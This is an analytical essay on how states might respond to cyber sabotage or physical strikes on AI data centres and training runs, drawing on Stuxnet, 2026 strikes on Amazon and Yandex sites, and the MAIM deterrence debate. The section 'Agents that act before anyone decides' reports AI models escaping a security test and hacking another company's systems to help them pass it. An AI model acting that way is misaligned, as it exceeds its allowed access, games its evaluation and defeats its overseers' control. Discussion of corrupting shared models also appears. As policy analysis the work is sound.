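Stuxnet replaced an air strike only if one would otherwise have happened. American officials reportedly considered another use of military force politically untenable after the invasion of Iraq, so Stuxnet probably did not replace an American attack. It may have replaced an Israeli one, since Israel was pressing for a strike and the joint operation gave Washington a way to reassure it. But Israeli leaders might have held back even without Stuxnet, as they did in many later years when they threatened to attack.

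Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the bombing of Natanz, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment. Stuxnet may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, as some writers claim, but its contribution cannot be separated from other causes. Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy, and voters had elected a president who promised to get them lifted. Stuxnet's effect on the centrifuges had faded long before the deal, so at most it gained some time for diplomacy. The deal did more than Stuxnet to restrict enrichment, until the United States left it in 2018.

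According to HuffPost, Prime Minister Menachem Begin decided to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor after diplomacy, sabotage and assassination had failed to stop its construction. The saboteurs had used explosives rather than code, but as in Iran, a state first tried methods that were unlikely to start a war, then sent aircraft when the project continued.

This sequence counts against treating sabotage as a replacement for force, though it does not prove that sabotage causes later strikes. A government frightened enough of a project to sabotage it is also more likely to bomb it eventually, and it will naturally try the less risky method first. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that cyber operations more typically complement other kinds of power. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues similarly find in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026) that cyber effects helped stronger attackers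 in past wars, but that those attackers still needed physical force to get the result they wanted. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to change this by making cyberattacks faster and easier to repeat.

Sabotage avoided a war in 2021, but it may also have made the later bombing more likely. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within days of the 2021 blackout, and its stockpile of that uranium was one of the main reasons Israel gave for attacking in June 2025. The explosion in 2020 encouraged Iran to move work into a mountain, where only very large bombs might reach it. Sabotage was not the only cause. Iran had been breaking the limits in the 2015 deal since 2019, after the United States left it, and wanted something to bargain with.

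Bombing did not end the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme either. Stuxnet's makers bombed Iran's enrichment plants fifteen years after the cyberattack, and attacked again only eight months later.

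## How have states responded to physical strikes on data centres?

Several states openly attacked data centres in 2026, first in the Iran war and then in the war between Russia and Ukraine. None of these strikes is known to have started a war. Ukraine answered Russian strikes on its data centres by hitting Russian ones, and both sides then continued these attacks. But both wars were already so violent that it is hard to tell how much the attacks on data centres added to the violence.

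### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage to other organisations. According to the company's account, summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Banks and payment platforms lost digital services, according to the Modern War Institute. No deaths at the three sites are known.

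Two analysts writing for the Modern War Institute believe that Iran wanted to punish American companies and the local organisations that relied on them, and to threaten more attacks if its demands were not met. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Iran's own data centres were also attacked. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran linked to the state-owned Bank Sepah.

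Iran gave a clearer reason for a later attack, in July, when the Revolutionary Guard said it had fired several missiles at Amazon's data centre in Bahrain because American forces had attacked construction sites and civilian areas. Kartashov (2026), in *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, a report in a Russian government newspaper, adds that both sides had by then begun to hit roads, bridges and water plants. Since Iran presented the strike as a reply to attacks on quite different targets, it seems to have treated a data centre as one more valuable piece of infrastructure, with no special place on the escalation ladder.

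In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at the worst-hit sites. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this loss to two of the facilities damaged in March. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) describes the loss as covering Amazon's Bahrain region and one of its zones in the Emirates. If Iran's July missiles did what the Revolutionary Guard claimed, the March drones may not have caused all of the loss. Most customers had already recovered by using backups or copying data to other regions. An AI developer could protect a saved model the same way, but would still need to replace the chips to continue training.

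These strikes are weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a peacetime attack on an American company's data centre, because American forces were already bombing Iran. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain is known to have used force specifically in response to the damage at Amazon's sites. The more visible responses were commercial, with Amazon promising to replace the damaged equipment and insurers charging more to cover assets in the region.

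Foreign ownership of a site also makes it less clear which government would retaliate. An attack on an American data centre in the Emirates would harm an American company and violate Emirati territory, so each government could reasonably expect the other to respond. A state that wanted to hurt an American AI developer might therefore see the developer's overseas sites as safer targets than those in Texas.

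### The threat to Stargate

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi with backing from OpenAI and Nvidia, and originally meant to cover ten square miles. In September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Emirates was revising the plan after the Iranian attacks. In mid-October, the Council on Foreign Relations described the project as reportedly under review. That same week, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

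If the attacks did cause the revision, Iran changed a major AI project without hitting it. Iran could credibly threaten the campus because it had already struck similar buildings nearby and the campus could not move. A state would find it harder to threaten a specific act of cyber sabotage, because the warning would prompt the developer to look for an intruder. A government that wants to deter a rival's project, not only damage it, may therefore find physical strikes more useful than cyberattacks, even if they carry a higher risk of war.

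### Who struck first in Russia and Ukraine

The second series of attacks began in late September. The table lists the main strikes on data centres and related facilities that the two governments, the companies or news outlets reported over the next four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Russia | Internet providers in Kyiv | Internet problems for about 100,000 households |
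| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Four people killed; services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| 6 October (announced) | Russia | Four data centres in major cities | Russia claimed hits on all four |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; site shut down |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site disabled |
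| 10 October | Russia | A data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv | Extent of damage unclear |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Site shut down |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Unfinished building damaged; one person killed in the city |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VK, near St Petersburg | Users reported problems; VK denied any effect on services |

Russia's Defence Ministry said the Ukrainian data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the ministry also posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". Ukrainian officials said there was no sign of damage to military or state communications, but the foreign minister said civilians had lost access to air-raid warnings on their phones.

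President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Russian strikes an expanding "escalation operation". *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes him as saying "We always respond in kind" after the first attack on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The dates in the table support his claim that Ukraine was retaliating. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) likewise describes the Sasovo attack as the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion, and reports that Russia had already hit at least eight major data centres in Kyiv.

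It is not quite certain that Russia was the first to strike data centres. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones leave Russia offline for months* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Ukrainian drones had repeatedly struck data centres and network equipment in Russian regions more than a year earlier. Those attacks drew much less attention, so they were presumably on smaller sites.

President Vladimir Putin gave a different account at a business congress on 15 October. "They started it. They shouldn't have started it," he said, in remarks that covered energy facilities, warehouses and data centres. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he might have meant either Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres or Russia's on Ukrainian ones. He may also have been thinking of the summer, when Ukrainian drones hit the warehouses of Russian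 online retailers and the Kremlin promised more strikes in reply. If so, each leader could blame the other for escalating by choosing a different starting point, with Putin treating the attacks on Kyiv's data centres as retaliation for the warehouses and Zelensky treating them as a new escalation.

### Was Ukraine's reply in kind?

Ukraine and Russia used the same kind of weapon against the same kind of target, but Ukraine's strikes probably caused more disruption. They hit three of Yandex's six data centres, which have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Yandex's cloud service had about 64,000 customers, but the company has not said how many lost service. Russians had trouble paying for things, ordering taxis and reading email. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the outages also affected glucose monitoring for people with diabetes, and that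 customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food.

No deaths are known at the Yandex sites. Russia's strike on Datagroup killed four people but disrupted digital services much less than the Yandex attack did, since Datagroup kept all its services running. A government that ranked the two attacks only by deaths would therefore put them in the opposite order from one that ranked them only by disruption.

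### The nearest thing to an attack on AI training

The strikes on the Yandex sites were also the closest any state is known to have come to openly bombing a facility that trains advanced AI models. According to Antoniuk, the Sasovo site reportedly held two of the company's three AI supercomputers, and the Vladimir site held the third. Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. Russia would find it hard to replace their Nvidia A100 chips because it has little access to advanced American chips. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who think the infrastructure hit in October could take months or years to repair.

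But Ukraine was not trying to stop Russia from building a dangerous AI first. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russian leaders could therefore regard the loss as expensive and humiliating without fearing that they had lost a decisive advantage. Leaders of a country near the front of the race might react less calmly.

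The strike on Sberbank's site at Balakovo looks more like a preventive attack. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and a major AI developer. The site was due to open in early 2027 as the bank's largest data centre, with about 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The bank said all its services were working normally after the attack, as expected with the site still unfinished. The strike brought Ukraine little immediate benefit. Its main effect, if the damage was serious, would be to deny Russia computing power in 2027.

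Most reactions to the strikes in Russia were defensive. The digital development minister said his ministry was working with the Defence Ministry to protect Yandex's sites. Yandex arranged for competitors to help its customers move their data, and changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. Some companies looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*.

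Russia struck two more Ukrainian facilities on 10 October, two days after the fire at Sasovo. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) takes Putin's remarks to mean that Russia was retaliating for the attacks on its data centres. But Russia had already been hitting Ukrainian data centres for more than two weeks, so it might have attacked these two anyway.

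Russia is not known to have answered with a new kind of weapon or by attacking another country, although it is a nuclear-armed state and the open attacks on its main AI company may have destroyed all three of that company's supercomputers. That counts against the idea that bombing AI infrastructure must lead to a much wider war. However, Russia was already using most of its conventional weapons against Ukraine, so it had few ways to escalate further without using nuclear weapons or attacking a NATO member. A country at peace would have many more ways to escalate.

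### Is there a cyberattack to compare?

No state is known to have shut down a large data centre or an AI developer with a cyberattack in 2025 or 2026. The best available evidence for comparison with these strikes comes from attacks on related targets during the same wars.

Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, has suffered both cyber and physical attacks. In December 2023 Russian hackers wiped thousands of its servers, and about 24 million customers lost service, some of them for days. Hackers linked to Ukraine's security service reportedly retaliated against a Moscow internet provider. In September 2026 Russian drones hit Kyivstar's infrastructure during the attacks on data centres, and Ukraine responded to that campaign by sending drones to Yandex. In both cases Ukraine responded with the same kind of attack, which fits the theory of a firebreak between cyberattacks and physical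 ones.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The drones killed people and the hackers did not, so Ukraine may have been responding to the deaths. Ukraine was also bombing targets in Russia throughout the period, so the fact that it labelled a particular cyberattack as revenge doesn't show that it held back from physical force after the hack.

Bank Sepah has also been the target of both a cyberattack and a physical strike. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, the hacking group Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the bank's data, and customers had trouble using their accounts. The strike on the data centre in Tehran followed nine months later. Iran was firing missiles at its enemies in both months for much larger reasons, so it is impossible to isolate its response to either attack on the bank.

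Ukrainian military intelligence has also used a cyberattack to cause some of the same problems as the Yandex strikes. According to OSW, a Warsaw research institute, it flooded Russia's fast payment system and the telecoms company TransTeleCom with traffic. Hundreds of thousands of people could not make quick transfers or online payments, and some could not pay for fuel or public transport. The two attacks annoyed the public in similar ways for a few days, but only the drone strikes were likely to cause months of delay. A flood of traffic does not destroy servers, so operators can restore service once it stops, whereas Yandex had to replace burnt equipment.

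### Separating the target from the war

Measuring how much a strike on a data centre adds to escalation requires knowing what the victim would have done without it. The war in Ukraine provides no clear baseline. Kullab (2026), in *Russia pounds Kyiv with aerial strikes, killing at least 12 people*, describes an unprecedented sixth straight day of heavy attacks on the capital on 1 September, three weeks before the first strikes in the table. Violence on that scale would hide all but the most extreme response to a damaged data centre.

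Drone counts do not show whether the exchange over data centres was escalating. Russia said that it intercepted 399 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Sasovo attack. Six nights later, when Ukraine hit the Sberbank site, more than 900 drones attacked Russia, and a steel plant in the same city was also a target, according to Radio Svoboda's *Дроны атаковали дата-центр Сбербанка и металлургический завод в Балакове*. The increase might reflect a growing exchange over data centres, or Ukraine might simply have had more drones ready and more targets that night.

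The clearest change was in the scope of the war. Within a month, both sides were regularly targeting large data centres. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) calls the Yandex attacks a new phase in Ukraine's air campaign, so by RAND's definition they may count as escalation even if the war did not become deadlier. Similarly, after a single preventive strike on an AI training site, the attacker's rivals might feel free to bomb other sites, including the attacker's own.

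None of these cases involved a leading AI training site on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Russia has nuclear weapons, but its AI industry is far behind. The United States has both nuclear weapons and leading AI developers, but Iran hit Amazon's general cloud sites in the Gulf, thousands of miles from where those developers train their best models.

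## Would the restraint seen so far extend to attacks on AI training facilities?

The victim's government would probably show restraint after a cyberattack that spoiled a training run in quiet times, if nobody died and the government could keep the incident private. Restraint would be much less dependable in a military crisis, or if the victim's leaders believed that AI would decide the balance of power. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a leading developer's training run, so the answer depends on how training sites differ from the power grids, centrifuge halls and cloud sites that states have attacked.

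### How much the two capitals think is at stake

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a strategist at RAND, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI affect the risk of an attack more than the actual pace of progress does. A government that thinks a month's delay could decide its future may fight over the loss of a training run that another government would accept.

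Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent expected it to reduce the risk. Sixty-three per cent expected AI with human-level abilities in all fields by 2032. But only 29 per cent wanted the United States to favour speed over safety, while 32 per cent favoured safety over speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance.

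More than 93 per cent of these respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably take AI more seriously than most generals or senators do. The published results also do not cover how Washington should respond if a rival sabotaged an American project. Official policy puts more weight on speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

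Chinese leaders seem less convinced that AI is a race with one winner. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart. *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, even argued that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success.

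Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for limits on AI and chose its quotations to show that China might cooperate. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay did not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view.

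A government that calls for caution might not regard a few lost months as a national defeat, but it might still resent the attack for other reasons. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing sees foreign calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website urged countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others in AI. An American attack on a Chinese training site in the name of safety would fit both complaints. Chinese leaders could treat even modest damage as part of a campaign against China's rise, and respond to that campaign rather than to the damage alone.

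### When delay looks like defeat

Sabotage of a power grid causes temporary economic losses, but sabotage of a training run could also put the victim behind in the race to AGI. If the victim's leaders think that the first country to reach AGI will keep the lead, they may expect to stay behind for good.

A cyberattack that set back AI training by months would give the victim a motive to retaliate that most victims of cyberattacks have lacked. The victim could not recover the lost time, but it could delay the attacker by just as long by damaging the attacker's data centres. This motive does not depend on public anger, and a victim with no access to the attacker's networks might use missiles.

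Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes simulations in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. A government that had just lost its lead to sabotage would be in the same position. But dangers shared by both sides could make it more cautious. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and suggests that risks such as misuse, or AI that does not do what its makers intended, could create conditions for cooperation.

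The political scientist James Fearon gives the best reason to expect calmer behaviour. In the same collection as Mueller, he argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. He reasons that the state could not test such a plan, and that the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. A nuclear power whose AI development was set back a year could therefore still deter an invasion. If its leaders accepted this, they would have little reason to risk nuclear war over a training run.

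Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he may be wrong about how leaders would react, since a mistaken fear can also start a war. Mueller points out that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because they want investment, and that they shape opinion more than the US government does. A saboteur should expect less restraint from the country it attacks the more that country's leaders believe these companies.

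The saboteur would also struggle to tell which runs matter most. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify an attack, and that there is no obvious threshold for launching one. In the 2026 survey, 39 per cent of experts were confident that there would be reliable warning signs of AGI and 39 per cent were sceptical. The saboteur might therefore ruin a run that it considered routine but the victim considered decisive.

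### Computers that also serve banks and armies

A centrifuge hall only enriches uranium, but the machines that train a model can also run models for banks, hospitals and armed forces. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 collection, describe civilian and military AI as "virtually indistinguishable". This makes restraint less likely, because an attacker trying to delay one project may interrupt services it did not know about. The loss of Amazon's sites in the Gulf interrupted banking, and players in the 2017 Naval War College game worried most about attacks whose effects spread to other sectors.

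The danger is greatest if a site supports military warning systems. Seventy-three per cent of the surveyed practitioners named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI. Eighty-nine per cent opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems by itself, but AI could still help process warnings under that limit. If a data centre doing this work failed during a crisis, officers might think an enemy was disabling their warning systems before a larger attack. A site that only trained models would not create this risk, so attackers and victims both have an interest in keeping the two kinds of work apart. But developers have a commercial reason to mix them, since running whatever work is available keeps expensive chips busy.

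### Finding out that a model is wrong

Silent corruption of results predates Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware with core components from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Its makers designed it to spread through a facility so that computers there would produce the same wrong answers. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and identifies Iran as the target. No Iranian response is publicly known, but Iran may never have found the malware.

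Corruption causes no escalation while it stays hidden. Once the victim finds it, the loss can be much larger than one training run. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) warns that a flaw planted in a widely shared model would pass to every application built on it. The developer would have to work out which other models, programs and decisions had relied on the corrupted model, and its government might have to stop using them all until it knew which were affected.

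A government in that position could become more cautious or more dangerous. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, many players who knew their nuclear command system was vulnerable said the vulnerability made them more restrained, but some teams automated launches or gave junior commanders more authority. Losing an AI model is less alarming than losing control of nuclear weapons, so both reactions would probably be weaker. Caution would be most useful if the government had people who could still do the work without the model.

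Cyberattacks carry a risk that missile strikes do not, because the victim may not discover them until much later. An attacker who corrupts a model during a calm month cannot choose when the victim will find out. Defenders search their networks hardest during a crisis, so they may discover an old operation, perhaps one the attacker has already abandoned, just when they are most likely to read it as preparation for war.

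Discovering an attack would also change how the victim interpreted later failures. Vićić and colleagues' model of sabotage predicts that a government that expects sabotage will blame setbacks on its enemies instead of its own engineers. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer that had found one real attack could easily mistake some of these failures for further attacks.

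### What would hold a victim back

Few people work among the machines in a data centre, so an attack on one need not kill anyone. That should reduce the demand for revenge after a missile strike as well as after a cyberattack. Drones hit Amazon and Yandex sites in 2026 with no known deaths. A cyberattack's advantage over a physical strike is therefore smaller at a data centre than at a busy factory or railway. A government could make an attack on its data centres riskier by building them near towns, which Mueller mentions as a way to make threats of retaliation more believable.

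Private ownership could also favour restraint. A company that suspects sabotage may say nothing to avoid alarming investors and customers, and a government cannot retaliate for an attack it never hears about. But the company also controls the evidence, which an employee could leak at any time. Mueller describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled than America's. Beijing might therefore learn of sabotage sooner than Washington, and would find it easier to keep the news from the public.

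An operator can mistake sabotage for a technical fault, as Iran did at Natanz. That mistake is even more plausible in a large training run, where ordinary failures are frequent. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* adds that cyber intrusions and interference with cooling or power leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike. An attack that burned out a large part of the site would lose most of these advantages.

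A developer with recent saved copies of its model can repeat the training lost in an attack. The American AI industry is also hard to cripple by attacking a few sites, because it is large and varied. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the industry even more resilient, as part of a strategy to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race. Physical damage could hurt Chinese developers more, because American export controls limit their access to the most advanced chips. Attacks that destroyed the same number of chips could therefore provoke different responses, since a Chinese developer might wait years for replacements that an American one could order.

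States have also long tolerated spying on technology companies, so a victim that finds an intruder may assume that it came to steal. That assumption is sensible for China, which Mueller thinks may prefer to copy American advances and apply them better. CNAS likewise recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first. But this tolerance developed around industrial secrets, and a government that believed a model would decide the balance of power might treat its theft as no better than its destruction.

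### One failed run in a quiet month

This hypothetical scenario shows how these features could combine. An American developer finds that a model has been getting worse during three months of training, and that restoring recent saved copies does not help. Engineers suspect faulty chips, since accidental corruption is common. Then they find an intruder's tools on one machine.

The tools could belong to a saboteur, or to a spy who happened to be in the network when the chips failed. Suppose that in quiet times sabotage causes one in 100 failures like this, and that investigators are 20 times as likely to find such tools after sabotage as after an accident. The chance of sabotage is then about 17 per cent. The company privately tells the government, which suspects China but cannot prove it.

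Most of the earlier findings point to a mild response. The lost work represents about $1.3 billion of computing time at a gigawatt site. NotPetya cost far more and did not provoke armed force. Under almost every published legal position, the loss would not count as an armed attack. The public does not know about the attack and so does not demand revenge, and both governments can avoid a confrontation by staying silent, as Carson's theory predicts. American officials would probably tighten security, complain privately or order a cyber operation in return. They would be very unlikely to use armed force unless the president believed that the country had lost the race because of the three lost months.

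### The same failure during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose the engineers find the same tools while Chinese ships are surrounding Taiwan, and an employee tells a newspaper. Officials think China has far more reason to attack than usual, so they start from a one in five chance of sabotage. The same evidence raises that chance to 83 per cent. This still leaves a one in six chance that the run failed by accident, although most people would find the evidence convincing.

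Officials would then have to decide what the sabotage meant. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise, members of Congress played the US government in an imagined Taiwan crisis, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days and later corrupted the data that American logistics software relied on. CSIS warns that leaders could lose time deciding whether such disruption was a signal, a preparation for war or the start of an attack. The exercise tested American defences rather than retaliation, so it does not show which interpretation officials would choose.

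The armed forces might also use earlier models from the same developer. Commanders would have to decide whether to trust those models just when they most needed help with planning. If they switched the models off, they would lose some capability without any further action by the enemy.

If an attack became public, the government could not stay silent, but the public would not necessarily demand war. Surveys suggest that people want less retaliation when hackers cause a loss without killing anyone, and a small cyber operation might satisfy them. The president could weaken that effect by calling the model vital to national defence. Wargame results are also mixed. Teams in the Naval War College's games left large cyberattacks unanswered even during a crisis. Most players in the CSIS game about China said that the United States was at war, but apparently not because of the cyberattack alone.

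The most plausible danger is therefore that the sabotage would add to other reasons for using force. A president already considering strikes on Chinese forces might approve them sooner or add data centres to the target list. China could make the same mistake if one of its own training runs failed that week.

Malware's advantage over a physical strike is also smaller in the crisis than in the quiet month. In the quiet month, malware would be much safer than a drone attack on the same site, which would have removed both the secrecy and any doubt that an attack had happened. In the crisis, malware has already lost the secrecy and most of that doubt. It still causes no visible destruction and is probably easier to answer with another cyber operation. Those advantages might prevent a war, but a saboteur could count on them less.

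### Agents that act before anyone decides

AI agents that can hack by themselves could make both versions harder to control. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. No government had ordered the attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a report that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment. If an escaped Chinese model broke into an American training site during a Taiwan crisis, Washington might not believe Beijing's denial of responsibility, even if it were true.

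AI agents also weaken one reason for past restraint. Borghard and Lonergan expected pauses between cyberattacks because people need time to regain access to a target. Of the 42 survey respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, most of them specialists, 92 per cent thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities by themselves. If agents can open new routes into a network in hours, both sides could keep attacking without a pause to calm down.

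The practitioners ranked AI that speeds up military decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, and 67 per cent wanted to prohibit autonomous cyber operations. But 59 per cent named slow responses as one of the most serious gaps in defences against AI threats. Governments can reconcile these views in part by letting agents isolate infected machines while people decide whether to retaliate. An agent that wrongly cuts a training cluster off from the internet does little harm, but one that attacks a Chinese network could start the exchange of attacks its owners fear.

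A government would not need to launch an armed response within minutes of losing a training run. Responding quickly would not recover the lost work, and a few days of investigation could show that a faulty chip was the cause. AI agents may speed up that investigation. A government would feel pressure to hurry mainly if it feared that the next attack would disable something its armed forces needed, and that fear is more reasonable during a crisis.

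After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting gives little further detail. The public statements don't specify whether launching an automated cyberattack in response to suspected sabotage would count as a military decision.

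## Can cyber sabotage replace strikes as a way to stop a rival's AI project?

Cyber sabotage could probably replace a strike if a government wanted a delay of a few months and the victim was slow to notice. It is a poor substitute if the government wants a delay of a year or more, because the victim learns from each attack it discovers and each repetition raises the risk of war. Like sabotage, even a large bombing campaign would probably only delay a determined rival.

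### The ladder and its missing rung

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based MAIM on the fear of superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly every task that matters to a state's power. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so the state would disable the project first. If every state expected its rivals to do this, none would gain by racing.

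Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder whose lower rungs matter most here. A state can spy to learn whether it needs to act, carry out covert sabotage that may pass for ordinary faults, or stop work with an overt cyberattack rather than bombs. They call the line between these steps and physical attacks the "kinetic threshold", and they want governments to improve their cyber options so that frightened leaders have less reason to cross it. They also want developers to build data centres in remote places, so that fewer people would die if a state used missiles anyway. But if Mueller is right that sites near towns make threats of retaliation more believable, remote sites would weaken deterrence.

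Better cyber options could let states sabotage AI projects without physical strikes, but placing AI facilities at remote sites would reduce deaths from either kind of attack. Iran avoided open conflict after both Stuxnet and the 2020 explosion at Natanz, neither of which is known to have killed anyone. Remote sites might therefore reduce the risk of war even if cyberattacks are no less likely to escalate than physical strikes.

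Cyber sabotage also works only if the victim's defences are weak enough to allow it. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, argues that strong cyber defences would leave an attacker with only missiles. Delaney uses similar reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* to conclude that someone who wants MAIM to work might advise developers not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor each other's projects and sabotage them without bombs.

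Few developers would agree to leave their networks open to sabotage, because thieves could get in the same way. A government that thought its lead depended on one company's model would probably order the company to tighten security. The rival would then lose its mildest options at the time it was most afraid.

### What would justify an attack?

Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds no equivalent of a missile launch. A government can see missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to hit back. AI developers advance in many small steps and may do some of the work at hidden sites. If American training runs grew a little larger every month, China would have to decide which increase justified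 sabotage.

They also doubt that an attacker could be confident of success, since developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. The victim can also threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks. Chinese leaders considering even a cyberattack would therefore have to weigh a small chance of nuclear war against a danger that might never arise.

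In a reply beneath the article, someone writing as one of the MAIM paper's authors proposes a specific red line: a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. The commenter argues that such a fleet would probably take months to produce a decisive lead, so rivals would have time to detect and disrupt it. Governments could also use talks to refine their red lines.

That is a better trigger than the size of a data centre because it identifies the dangerous activity. But a company could approach the threshold gradually by handing its research to AI one task at a time. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a data centre was doing research or serving customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than MAIM's proposers admit.

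In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that this uncertainty would lead each government to watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats could speed up the race, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack.

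Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, MAIM's threat of physical strikes is largely a bluff, and MAIM depends on spying and cyberattacks. The lack of evidence about how well such cyberattacks would work is therefore a serious problem for MAIM.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. One objection is that governments may lack the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology as part of their job. They add that many American security analysts already know the arguments for MAIM, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

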